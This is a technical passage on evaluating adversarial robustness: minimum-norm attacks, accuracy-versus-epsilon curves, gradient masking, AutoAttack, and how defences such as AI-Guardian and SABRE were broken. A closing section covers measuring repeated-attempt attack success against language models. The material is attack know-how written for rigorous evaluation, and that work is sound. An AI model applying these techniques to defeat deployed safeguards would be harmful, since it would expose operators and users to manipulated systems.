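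DDN works only for L2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to L∞ and other norms in an attack called FMN. It uses the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is negative when the model errs. Starting from the unaltered image, FMN repeats these steps:

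1. Compute the margin and its gradient with respect to the image.
2. If the model is still right and the attack has never fooled it, estimate how far away the nearest error is and set ε to that estimate.
3. If the model is right but the attack has fooled it before, ε is probably slightly too small, so enlarge it by a small fraction γ.
4. If the model is wrong, save the perturbation if it is the smallest so far. Then reduce ε by the fraction γ, or to the size of the smallest successful perturbation if that is lower.
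5. Move the perturbation a short way in the direction that reduces the margin.
6. Pull it back into the ball of size ε, and clip any colour value that has left the range from 0 to 1.

The estimate in step 2 treats the network as linear. For L∞, it divides the margin by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient and adds the result to the current perturbation's size. If an unaltered image has a margin of 2 and the gradient's absolute values add up to 60, then moving every colour value by 2/60 would bring the margin to zero, and 2/60 is 8.5/255. Real networks are not linear, so this is only a starting point. (*HO-FMN* (2024), a follow-up on tuning the attack's settings, describes a version that begins with no limit on ε at all.)

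After the first success, ε moves back and forth across the boundary between right and wrong answers. For example, if an image's distance is 8.5, γ is 5%, and the perturbation keeps up with every change in ε, a success at 10 is followed by attempts at 9.5, 9.03, 8.57 and 8.15. The last attempt fails, so ε goes back up to 8.55. FMN makes these swings smaller by gradually reducing both γ and the length of the move in step 5, and finally returns the smallest perturbation that worked.

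Pintor and colleagues ran FMN for 1,000 steps, but it rarely needed more than 100 to get within 10% of its final result. A fast attack doesn't necessarily produce the lowest curve, though. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, FMN's median L∞ distance was 0.032, or about 8.2/255, so half the images survived at 8/255. The best evaluation known at the time found 44.0% accuracy at that budget. Pintor and colleagues used only 1,000 test images, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about six points. They acknowledge that for L2 and L∞ their attack is only comparable to the others, especially on robust models.

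In AttackBench, too, two versions of APGD (a refinement of PGD) combined with the binary search gave the best L∞ results on CIFAR-10. FMN was not among the top five on CIFAR-10, though it came third on ImageNet. A sensible procedure is to use a minimum-norm attack for the whole curve, run the strongest available fixed-budget attack at the nominal budget and a few larger ones, and keep the smallest distance that either attack finds for each image.

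### Why better attacks can only lower the curve

If an attack fools the model on an image with a perturbation of size 9, the image's true distance is at most 9. An attack can thus overestimate a distance but never underestimate it, and the measured curve lies on or above the true curve for the same images at every ε. (Certificates bound the curve from below.)

Suppose a weaker attack finds distances of 0, 4, 6, 9, 10, 11, 12, 15 and 20 for the first nine of the ten images, and finds nothing for the tenth. The two curves compare as follows.

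| ε (in units of 1/255) | True accuracy | Accuracy under the weaker attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 8 | 60% | 70% |
| 10 | 30% | 50% |
| 16 | 10% | 20% |
| 21 | 0% | 10% |

The weaker attack overstates accuracy by 10 points at the nominal budget of 8/255 and by 20 points at 10/255, so the measured drop between the two budgets is 20 points instead of 30. With an accuracy floor of 35%, the true headroom past 8/255 is 2/255, but the weaker attack would give 4/255. An evaluator who tunes the attack only at the nominal budget can therefore overstate the headroom by more than the error at that budget suggests.

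Several attacks together give a lower curve than any of them alone if the evaluator combines the results image by image. Suppose that, out of ten images, one attack fools the model on images 1 to 5 and another on images 4 to 8. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but the model classifies only two images correctly under both, so the combined accuracy is 20%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-example reporting, partly because it avoids the confusing result that model A is more robust to one attack and model B to another.

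Cinà and colleagues apply the same rule to every attack in AttackBench. For each image they keep the smallest distance that any attack found, and they draw the resulting curve as the best available estimate. They then score each attack by how close its own curve comes:

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^{*}}$$

Here ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the point where the best curve reaches zero, A is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best curve. An attack that finds nothing scores 0, and one that matches the best known distance on every image scores 1. In the example, ρε₀ is 0.9 × 21 = 18.9. The area under the weaker attack's curve is 10.8 and the area under the true curve is 9.05, so the attack's optimality is 8.1/9.85, or about 82%. In a real test nobody knows the true curve, and a new attack can lower the best known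 curve, just as a better attack on a cipher can reduce its margin. No attack in AttackBench reached 100%, so each missed some distances that another found.

### Checks on a finished curve

Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist from flaws they had seen in published evaluations. Its most serious items include a precise threat model, attacks adapted to the defence, released code and trained models, a report of clean accuracy, and an accuracy-versus-epsilon curve. Other items cover pitfalls that apply only to some defences, such as failing to average over a defence's randomness. In the first item, they warn readers not to follow the list mindlessly. A worthless defence could satisfy the whole list, and some of the strongest defences, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, don't satisfy all of it.

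The checks below need little more than the curve. The first four come from the checklist.

1. Accuracy never rises with ε. If it does, the attack at the larger budget missed perturbations that the attack at the smaller budget had found. This can only happen when the evaluator runs a separate attack at each budget, because a curve drawn from sorted distances cannot rise.
2. The axis extends until accuracy reaches zero. If it stops earlier, readers cannot tell whether the attack would ever have succeeded on the remaining images.
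3. An attack without a budget limit succeeds on every image. The attacker could simply replace the picture with one from another class, so a failure means that the attack is faulty. On a minimum-norm curve, failures appear as a plateau above zero. (A model that gives the same answer to every input is an exception, since no attack can change its answer.)
4. The curve respects known limits. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey, so a model with ten equally common classes cannot be right more than 10% of the time. In MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is below 9, so a larger median adversarial distance is impossible.
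5. The evaluator shows the sampling error.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues turned the third check into an automatic test. They run the attack on a small random sample with no perturbation limit, and count a single failure as a warning. Failure usually means that the search has got stuck in a flat region, where the gradient gives no useful direction, and the remedy is to change the attack's loss function. They stress that passing all six of their tests does not prove that a stronger attack would fail.

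For the fifth check, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1−p)/n). At 60% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 30 points either way for ten images, 3 points for 1,000 and 1 point for 10,000. The size of a cliff needs a different calculation because both accuracies come from the same images. The drop from 60% to 30% is the share of images with distances above 8 and up to 10. With 1,000 images, the standard error of that share is about 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 if the two accuracies were treated as independent.

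A band around the whole curve has to be wider because it must hold at every ε at once. For 95% confidence, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a half-width of √(ln 40/(2n)), which is 4.3 points for 1,000 images and 1.4 for 10,000. The band accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of images, so if the attack is weak, the entire band can lie above the true curve.

### AI-Guardian

Zhu, Zhang and Chen presented a defence called AI-Guardian at the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and reported 98% accuracy under attack. Carlini (2023) chose to study it in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* because the curves in their paper already suggested that the evaluation was wrong.

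The published success rates failed three of the checks. On MNIST, one attack succeeded 20% of the time at a distortion of 0.75 but less than 10% of the time at 1.0, and every plot contained similar reversals. No attack reached 100% success. At an L∞ distortion of 2.0, twice the full range of colour values, attacks still succeeded less than 30% of the time, even though that budget lets the attacker replace any image with any other. The paper also claimed that an attacker who replaced the central 90% of an image would succeed less than 15% of the time. Carlini calls this exceptionally unlikely but not impossible, because a model could in principle classify images by their edges.

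These figures show why a curve that stays high at absurdly large distances is evidence of a weak attack rather than a robust model. Taken at face value, they would have given AI-Guardian an enormous safety margin. Finding the model's true accuracy required an attack designed for this defence.

Before classifying an image, AI-Guardian overwrites some of its pixels with a secret pattern. Its designers trained the network to respond to such images with shuffled labels, and the server then reverses the shuffle. An attacker is supposed to know the network but not the pattern, its position or the shuffle. Carlini recovered all three:

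- To find which pixels the defence overwrites, he changed one pixel at a time in a blank image. If the output stayed the same, the defence was discarding that pixel. A 28-by-28 MNIST image needs 785 queries.
- To find the shuffle, he tried briefly to turn each class into every other class on the unprotected network. The easiest target for each class was its shuffled label, because training had already linked the two.
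- To find the pattern, he adjusted a guess by gradient descent until its outputs matched those of the defended model. This needed no new queries.

Each stage worked on all 100 models he trained for the test. Knowing the secrets, he attacked the designers' own models at an L∞ budget of 0.25, the budget the original paper considered, and reduced their accuracy to 0%. In 92% of cases he got the particular wrong label he wanted. His introduction puts the remaining robustness at 8%, presumably the share of cases where he did not get that label. GPT-4 wrote all of the attack code from his instructions. The designers acknowledged that the attack works.

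### Faulty attack code

A curve can also be too high because the attack code has a bug. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor and colleagues found one in the PGD implementations of the four most widely used Python libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. All four returned the last image of the search, even if the model classified it correctly and had misclassified an earlier one, so an evaluator could count a successful attack as a failure. A small wrapper fixes this by recording every image the attack tries and keeping the best one. Cinà and colleagues built one into AttackBench.

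In tests of 102 implementations of 20 attacks, versions of the same attack performed very differently. Under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, APGD scored an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and about 26% in the ART library. The ART version restarts its search five times by default instead of once, so it used up its allotted passes through the model before it could try smaller budgets. But for L∞ on ImageNet, the original APGD did worse, scoring 39.1% against 97% for the version in AdvLib, another library, which uses a different loss function by default. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises practitioners to audit an implementation before they use it to judge a model.

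Some of these faults are easy to notice. The original code of one attack crashes unless its starting points fool the model on every image. Foolbox's version of the same attack succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images under L∞ with no budget limit, which the third check would catch. Other faults pass that check. Foolbox's PGD for L1 succeeded on every image without a limit, but the perturbations it found were much larger than necessary, so its optimality was only 55.6%. Only a comparison with other attacks on the same images would expose this.

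Designers of defences make mistakes in their evaluation code too. SABRE, a defence accepted at the same conference in 2024, showed clear signs of gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the masking to a bug in the original evaluation code, and correcting one line reduced SABRE's robust accuracy to 0%. The designers then modified the defence, but he found a second bug, and fixing it brought accuracy below that of the baseline. They changed the code twice more. He broke the first of these versions by disabling one line during the attack, and the second by adding a minus sign to one of the attack's settings.

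## Varying the strength of the attack at a fixed budget

A robustness curve can be too high even when the attack code has no bugs, because the attack may have stopped too early. Evaluators check for this with an attack-strength sweep, usually at the nominal budget, in which they increase the attacker's effort but keep the model and the permitted perturbations the same. Any drop in accuracy therefore means that the earlier estimate was too high.

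### Steps, restarts, losses and queries

An evaluator can strengthen an attack by running each search for more steps or by restarting it from more random points in the perturbation ball. The evaluator can also use a different loss function, which changes the direction of the steps, add other kinds of attack, or let a black-box attacker send more queries.

In 2017 Mądry and his colleagues invited other researchers to attack two of their adversarially trained networks. *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) opened the white-box leaderboard for the MNIST network on 6 November with the results of some standard attacks, which amount to a small sweep of attack strength at a fixed L∞ budget of 0.3.

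| Attack | Gradients computed per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random starts | 5,000 | 89.62% |

An evaluator who had stopped after one step would have overstated accuracy by at least 6.7 points.

The attacker's knowledge of the model also matters. In *cifar10 challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) list the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy as 63.39% under the best black-box attack, from July 2017. They published the weights that December, and 20-step PGD with full access reduced accuracy to 47.04%.

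The choice of loss function can matter more than extra steps. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares PGD under three losses on the same models. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, accuracy under attack was 62.09%, 60.86% or 61.16%, depending on the loss, and switching between losses during the attack lowered it to 59.97%. On another model, one loss left accuracy at 56.00% and the other two left it at about 52%, so an evaluator who used only the first loss would have overestimated the model's robustness without knowing it.

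### Plotting a sweep

A sweep is easiest to read with robust accuracy on the vertical axis and effort on a logarithmic horizontal axis, since going from 10 steps to 20 usually matters far more than going from 1,000 to 1,010. Passes through the network are a fairer unit of effort than steps, because some attacks use more passes per step than others. Each attack gets its own line, and another line shows the accuracy left when an image counts as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If the evaluator counts an image as broken from the first success onwards, none of the lines can rise as effort increases.

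Reading the whole line off one long run is safe only if the attack behaves the same way whatever its total number of steps. The behavior of APGD, the refinement of PGD mentioned earlier, depends on that number. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it to adjust its own step size.

1. Start with steps of size 2ε, which are large enough to cross the whole ball.
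2. At set points, check progress. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Halve it also if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not change at the last check.
4. After halving, continue from the best point so far.

A longer run therefore spends more time exploring. Its loss climbs more slowly at first but ends higher, so a 1,000-step run stopped after 100 steps understates what the attack can do in 100 steps. Croce and Hein ran the attack separately with 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 steps.

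### When a plateau counts as convergence

An attack has converged when more effort of the same kind no longer changes the result. To test this, the evaluator can double the number of steps, then the number of restarts, and stop when another doubling breaks fewer additional images than a preset tolerance, such as 10 in 10,000. Restarts need a separate test because running a stuck search for more steps does not help.

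Even then, the plateau may come from the attack's settings rather than from the model. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations at seven different step sizes against robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except at extremely small step sizes, which gave no better results in the end. APGD reached a higher loss in every case. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

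A plateau under one attack also doesn't show how a model will perform under other attacks. Random self-ensemble, a CIFAR-10 defence, adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) attacked it at 8/255 with three black-box methods, each using up to 20,000 queries per image. Two of the methods estimate gradients by comparing the model's scores on slightly different inputs. They reduced accuracy from 86.1% on unaltered images to 79.7% and 78.7%. The third method, which doesn't estimate a gradient, reduced it to 48.6%. Dong and colleagues think the noise made the estimated gradients useless. A white-box attack reduced accuracy to 23.5%, so an evaluation using only the first two methods would have overstated accuracy by more than 50 points, even with 20,000 queries per image.

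When accuracy stops falling as attacks get stronger, only a certificate can prove that it won't fall much further. Croce and Hein report 93.96% accuracy under attack for an MNIST model with a proven lower bound of 93.32%, so no future attack can lower the figure by more than 0.64 points. For a verified CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, the gap is 0.40 points, with a proven accuracy of 32.24% and an attacked accuracy of 32.64%, though the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Most models on RobustBench have no useful lower bound, so evaluators have to judge from the variety of attacks that have failed.

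### The curves of 2019

Dong and colleagues argued that papers should report two accuracy curves for every defence, one against epsilon and one against attack strength (the number of iterations or queries). They ran 15 attacks on eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models, and found that the ranking of two defences could change with the number of iterations as well as with epsilon. They used the same attack settings for every model and left tuning for later, so tuned attacks would probably reduce accuracy below what some of their curves show.

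They also proposed using the strength curve to compare defences, so that one whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 iterations counts as more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10. This would make sense for a cipher, which is protected by the large number of operations needed to break it. But 90 more iterations take little computation for an attacker with white-box access, so on image classifiers this kind of resistance mostly shows how much effort an evaluation needs.

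In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) drew similar curves to compare attacks. Their own attack starts from an image that the model assigns to another class and follows the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image. Under the L2 norm, it came close to its final result after 10 to 20 queries to the model, while the Carlini–Wagner attack often needed several hundred. Each point on a curve uses the best settings for that number of queries, so it shows what a well-tuned attacker could achieve with that many.

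They also measured how much weaker the attacks become when an evaluator uses less computation. Their baseline used up to 1,000 steps, eight settings and five repetitions, and kept the best result for each image. With one setting instead of eight, the attacks did only 4% worse. With one setting and one repetition, they did 15% to 19% worse, so most of that loss came from dropping the repetitions. A badly chosen setting can weaken an attack much more. Changing the learning rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack by a factor of ten made it almost 50% worse.

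They attacked the MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues at 0.33, slightly more than its training budget of 0.3, using 1,000 images. Accuracy was 60.1% under tuned PGD, 53.4% under a variant of PGD with a different update rule, and 49.1% under their own attack. At 0.3, no later attack has lowered the network's accuracy more than two percentage points below the result of PGD with 50 restarts. An attack that has almost converged at the nominal budget can thus be far from adequate just outside it, so measuring headroom requires repeating the strength sweep at the larger budgets.

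### Gradient masking

Many false plateaus come from gradient masking, the problem of useless gradients that made SABRE look robust. It can happen by accident, and one common form is easy to follow in the formulas. Most attacks maximise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If zᵢ is the score of class i, pᵢ its probability and y the correct class, the gradient of this loss with respect to the image is

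$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the model is very confident, p_y is almost 1 and the other probabilities are almost 0, so every term is tiny. If the correct class leads all others by 110 points, 32-bit arithmetic rounds every term to exactly zero, and the attack has no direction to move in.

Such a lead may have nothing to do with robustness. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 100 turns a lead of 2 points into one of 200 but leaves every prediction the same, on ordinary and attacked images alike. Croce and Hein found an example in a CIFAR-10 model that classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. At a budget of 0.031, APGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while the same attack with another loss reduced it to 41.16%. Dividing the scores by a constant before attacking also made PGD with cross-entropy far more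 effective.

The loss they used, called the difference of logits ratio or DLR, divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and the third-highest score:

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −2/4, or −0.5. It is still −0.5 if the scores are 500, 300 and 100, so rescaling them no longer affects the attack. Croce and Hein tested how useful the loss is across 43 models. Under cross-entropy, replacing the best version of PGD with APGD lowered average accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00%. Also replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered it to 48.53%.

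A large difference between two losses is thus a warning sign of gradient masking, as is a black-box attack that does better than white-box attacks despite having less information. The failure of an unbounded attack, described with the checks on a finished curve, is another. A black-box attack did better on the MNIST network from the challenge, even though the network's published accuracy was nearly right. In Croce and Hein's tests, its accuracy was 90.57% under gradient-based APGD, whichever loss they used, but 88.56% under a black-box attack that changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help. The effect was larger under the L2 norm, for which the network was not trained. The Carlini–Wagner attack found a median perturbation of 3.24, and Brendel and colleagues reduced it to 1.15.

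### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines its four attacks image by image, so that a weakness in one does not decide the result. Croce and Hein fixed all its settings in advance, which prevents evaluators from tuning it badly or stopping it early. On each image it runs

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, once;
- APGD with a version of DLR that aims at a particular wrong class, for nine classes in turn;
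- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also for nine classes in turn;
- Square Attack, the black-box method just mentioned, with 5,000 queries.

Each run of the first three has 100 steps, which makes up to 1,900 steps altogether.

In 2020 Croce and Hein applied it to 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. For the remaining model, it gave an accuracy 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which came from an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps per image.

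Using different attacks proved essential. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under two of the other attacks. Another kept 79.28% under FAB, the same as its accuracy on unaltered images, but only 20.44% under Square Attack. Across the models, accuracy under the targeted DLR attack was always less than 12 percentage points higher than under the strongest of the four attacks. For each of the other three, the largest gap was between 59 and 89 points.

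AutoAttack has become a standard tool, and evaluators also use it to test models at different budgets. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, runs it at several L∞ budgets on 1,024 validation images. AutoAttack's designers recommend it as a minimal test and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. In March 2020, it reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.50%, but the public leaderboard already listed an attack that reduced it to 88.13%.

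In an April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, 16 of the 99 entries have a best known accuracy below the AutoAttack figure. Twelve of these differ by less than 0.4 points, and the other four by between 2 and just over 11. One model's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators attacked the older model it builds on and reused the perturbations. The accuracy of the defence that had resisted FAB fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, mainly because Square Attack ran with 30 restarts. AutoAttack may overestimate accuracy for more than these 16 entries, since some entries with two equal figures may not have been attacked any further.

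A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to a defence that interferes with all of them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 published defences whose designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and they conclude that adapting an attack to a defence can't be automated. Sweeping over steps and restarts therefore can't replace choosing a suitable attack first.

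### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing is a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the training loss when an image and its attacked version receive different logits, the scores a network gives to the classes. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (March 2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow claimed the best results so far on ImageNet against both white-box and black-box attacks. At an L∞ budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 1.5% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. Their attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker had to make the network give a particular wrong answer, chosen at random.

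Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the published models in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They first increased the number of PGD steps in the defence's own evaluation code from 20 to 100, which lowered accuracy significantly, although they do not say by how much. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged, for up to 1,000 steps. Under this attack, the model classified 0.6% of the images correctly and gave the attacker's chosen answer for 98.6%. When any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, accuracy was 0.1%.

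They also plotted the loss around individual images. Near the original image, the surface was sometimes lower and bumpier than that of an ordinary network, so gradient descent needed more steps to cross it. Logit pairing made the attack slower but did not make the model more robust at 16/255, where an ordinary network's accuracy was also roughly zero. A plot of accuracy against attack steps would have shown the defended network doing better than an ordinary one at few steps and the same at many.

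The comparison between 27.9% and 0.6% has a weakness. Kannan and colleagues accepted the new result but said that their figures came from different models, which they had not released. Strictly speaking, the attack showed that the public models were not robust and left the original claim without support. Later tests of a public model on smaller images agree with Engstrom and colleagues. The three targeted attacks that Brendel and colleagues tried left accuracies between 0.6% and 1.5% at a budget of 0.04, or about 10/255. The untargeted version of their own attack reduced accuracy to 42.5% at a budget of 0.0015, less than half of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

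### Years of attacks on two fixed models

The networks from the 2017 challenges have kept the same weights, and every result in the table is for a white-box attack, so the numbers have fallen only because attacks have improved.

| Date | Attack | MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2017 | PGD (50 starts for MNIST, one for CIFAR-10) | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| Aug 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% | 44.71% |
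| Oct 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% | 44.03% |
| Feb 2020 | PGD with more varied starting points | 88.13% | – |
| Mar 2020 | AutoAttack | 88.50% | 44.04% |
| Aug 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% | – |
| Apr 2026 | Best figure on RobustBench | – | 44.04% |

In almost four years of attacks, the MNIST network lost 1.62 points, or 162 of the 10,000 test images. Nearly half of this loss came in the first six months, since an attack from May 2018 had already reached 88.85%. The leaderboard stopped accepting submissions in May 2022. (It also lists a result of 88.06% from 29 February 2019, a date that did not exist.)

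The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack fell by about three percentage points in less than two years and has stayed level since. More than half of that drop came from simply running the original 20-step PGD attack with ten random starts instead of one, which lowered accuracy from 47.04% to 45.21% in August 2018. The first MNIST entry already used 50 starts, which may be one reason its figure held up better.

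The October 2019 results come from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019). Its attack targets each wrong class in turn instead of looking for any error. Its CIFAR-10 result differs from AutoAttack's by 0.01 points, or one image in 10,000. On another model, TRADES, the two results are 53.07% and 53.08%. This agreement is stronger evidence of convergence than a flat line from either attack alone, although the attacks are similar in that both use gradients and target particular classes.

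New attacks also reproduced old results in less computing time. The starting points in the February 2020 entry come from *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* (Tashiro, 2020). The method first looks for points where the model's outputs differ, then starts the search there rather than at random points in the ball. It did better than earlier attacks on robust models and was roughly 50 times faster on CIFAR-10. Plotted against computing time, accuracy would have fallen much sooner but levelled off at almost the same value.

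The two histories show that a sweep can detect some errors in reported robustness, but not all. Logit pairing failed as soon as someone ran PGD for longer, so a sweep over steps would have exposed it before publication. The errors in the figures for the challenge networks were small, and finding them took more restarts in one case and several years of new attacks in the other.

### Language models and the number of attempts

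Language models have no agreed epsilon. An attacker can send a chatbot any text, and changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the right response should stay the same. Evaluators can still vary the attacker's effort. The nearest equivalent to a sweep over restarts is to report the share of test tasks on which at least one of the first k attempts succeeds, for example for k = 1, 10 and 100.

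If every attempt on every task succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, then the success rate after k attempts is

$$S_k=1-(1-p)^k$$

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p = 5%, the chance of at least one success is 40% after ten attempts and 99.4% after a hundred. A low success rate on the first attempt would then offer almost no protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

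Random restarts on images are also repeated attempts, and this formula can fail badly for them. On the MNIST challenge network, one run of 100-step PGD reduced accuracy to 92.52%. If each of 50 runs had the same independent chance of success on every image, accuracy would drop to 0.9252⁵⁰, or about 2%, but the measured accuracy was 89.62%. For the CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 47.04% after one start. The same calculation gives 0.05% after ten starts, but the measured accuracy was 45.21%. The formula fails here because some images are misclassified in almost every run and most of the others in none.

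Tasks for a language model can differ in the same way. If task i has its own probability pᵢ, the success rate becomes the average over all n tasks:

$$S_k=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k$$

This is never higher than the value the simpler formula gives for the average probability, because (1−p)ᵏ is a convex function of p. The invented example below has 100 tasks and three ways of reaching the same 5% success rate on the first attempt.

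| Attempts | All tasks at 5% | Ten tasks at 41%, ninety at 1% | Ten tasks at 50%, ninety at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 18.6% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 67.1% | 10.0% |

The three models are indistinguishable in the first row, even though this attacker almost always succeeds eventually against the first model and never succeeds on 90 tasks with the last. The last column also levels off after about ten attempts but, as with images, that plateau holds only for this attack method.

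The measured curve can also rise faster than the simple formula predicts if the attacker learns from earlier replies. Suppose that the first attempt succeeds 5% of the time and, once the attacker has seen a refusal, each later attempt succeeds 10% of the time. Ten attempts then succeed on 63% of tasks instead of 40%. But repeating a refused message adds nothing if the model always gives the same answer to the same text. A report of the success rate over 100 attempts should therefore state whether the attacker sent new text each time, saw the replies, or started a new conversation, and whether the system would have blocked the account before the last attempt.

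An evaluator who has made n interchangeable attempts on a task, c of them successful, can estimate the success rate for any smaller k without running more tests. It is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include at least one success:

$$\hat S_k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With three successes in 100 attempts, the estimate for ten attempts is 27.3%. The evaluator then averages these estimates over the tasks. The method doesn't work for an attacker who learns, because the order of the attempts then matters.

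It also provides little information about tasks on which every attempt failed. If 100 independent attempts all fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate per attempt is below about 3%. At 3%, an attacker with ten attempts would still succeed about a quarter of the time.

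## How steeply adversarially trained models fail past their training budget

A network trained on MNIST digits lost almost half of its remaining accuracy when the attacker's budget grew by a tenth. By contrast, the accuracy of models trained on photographs mostly keeps falling past the training budget at about the same rate as before, or more slowly. Both kinds of model can still end up with very low accuracy at twice the budget.

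### The MNIST cliff

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at an L∞ budget of 0.3 and a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, then attacked both with PGD at budgets below and above those values. Both networks did at least as well below their training budget as at that budget. Mądry and colleagues note a sharp drop for MNIST shortly after 0.3 and mention no such drop for CIFAR-10. They published these results as a plot without numbers.

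The attacks by Brendel and colleagues at 0.33, described in the previous section, give an idea of the size of the drop.

| L∞ budget | Accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | none |
| 0.30 | 88.0% | best on the public leaderboard |
| 0.33 | 49.1% | Brendel and colleagues, on 1,000 images |

The network loses 10.8 points of accuracy between 0 and its training budget of 0.3, or 0.14 points per 1/255. It loses another 38.9 points over the next 0.03 (7.65/255), or 5.1 points per 1/255. Accuracy therefore falls about 36 times as fast just past the training budget as it did on average before it. At the earlier rate, accuracy at 0.33 would still have been about 87%.

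The sampling error for 1,000 images is small compared with the drop in accuracy, but the choice of attack has a larger effect. Accuracy at 0.33 was 60.1% under tuned PGD, which would make the slope 3.6 points per 1/255 instead of 5.1.

### Thresholding filters

The likely cause of the cliff lies in the network's first layer. This layer contains 32 small filters, each of which normally computes a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the trained network, they found that it used only three of them, and that each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter looks at one pixel at a time. For a pixel of value x, its output is

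$$\max(0,\ \alpha x-\beta)$$

where α and β are constants set by training. The output is exactly zero for every pixel darker than the threshold β/α.

Suppose the threshold is 0.35 (an invented value). A black pixel has the value 0, so an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise it only to 0.3, and the filter still outputs zero. With a budget of 0.4, the attacker can get a small signal through from every black pixel at once, and most of an MNIST image is black. All images pass through the same filters, so the attacker can start using the background at the same budget on every image. Many minimal adversarial distances would then lie just above the threshold, and the curve would fall steeply there because its steepness at each budget is the density of distances at that budget.

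Mądry and colleagues describe the filters but do not connect them with the drop, so this explanation is an inference. It accounts well for the nearly flat curve up to 0.3, but it is less clear why the threshold should be so close to 0.3. At that budget, black pixels stay at or below 0.3 and white pixels at or above 0.7, so any threshold in between separates them. A threshold of 0.5 would separate them for budgets up to 0.5. However, training at 0.3 does not particularly favor 0.5, and a lower threshold preserves more of the grey pixels at the edges of pen strokes.

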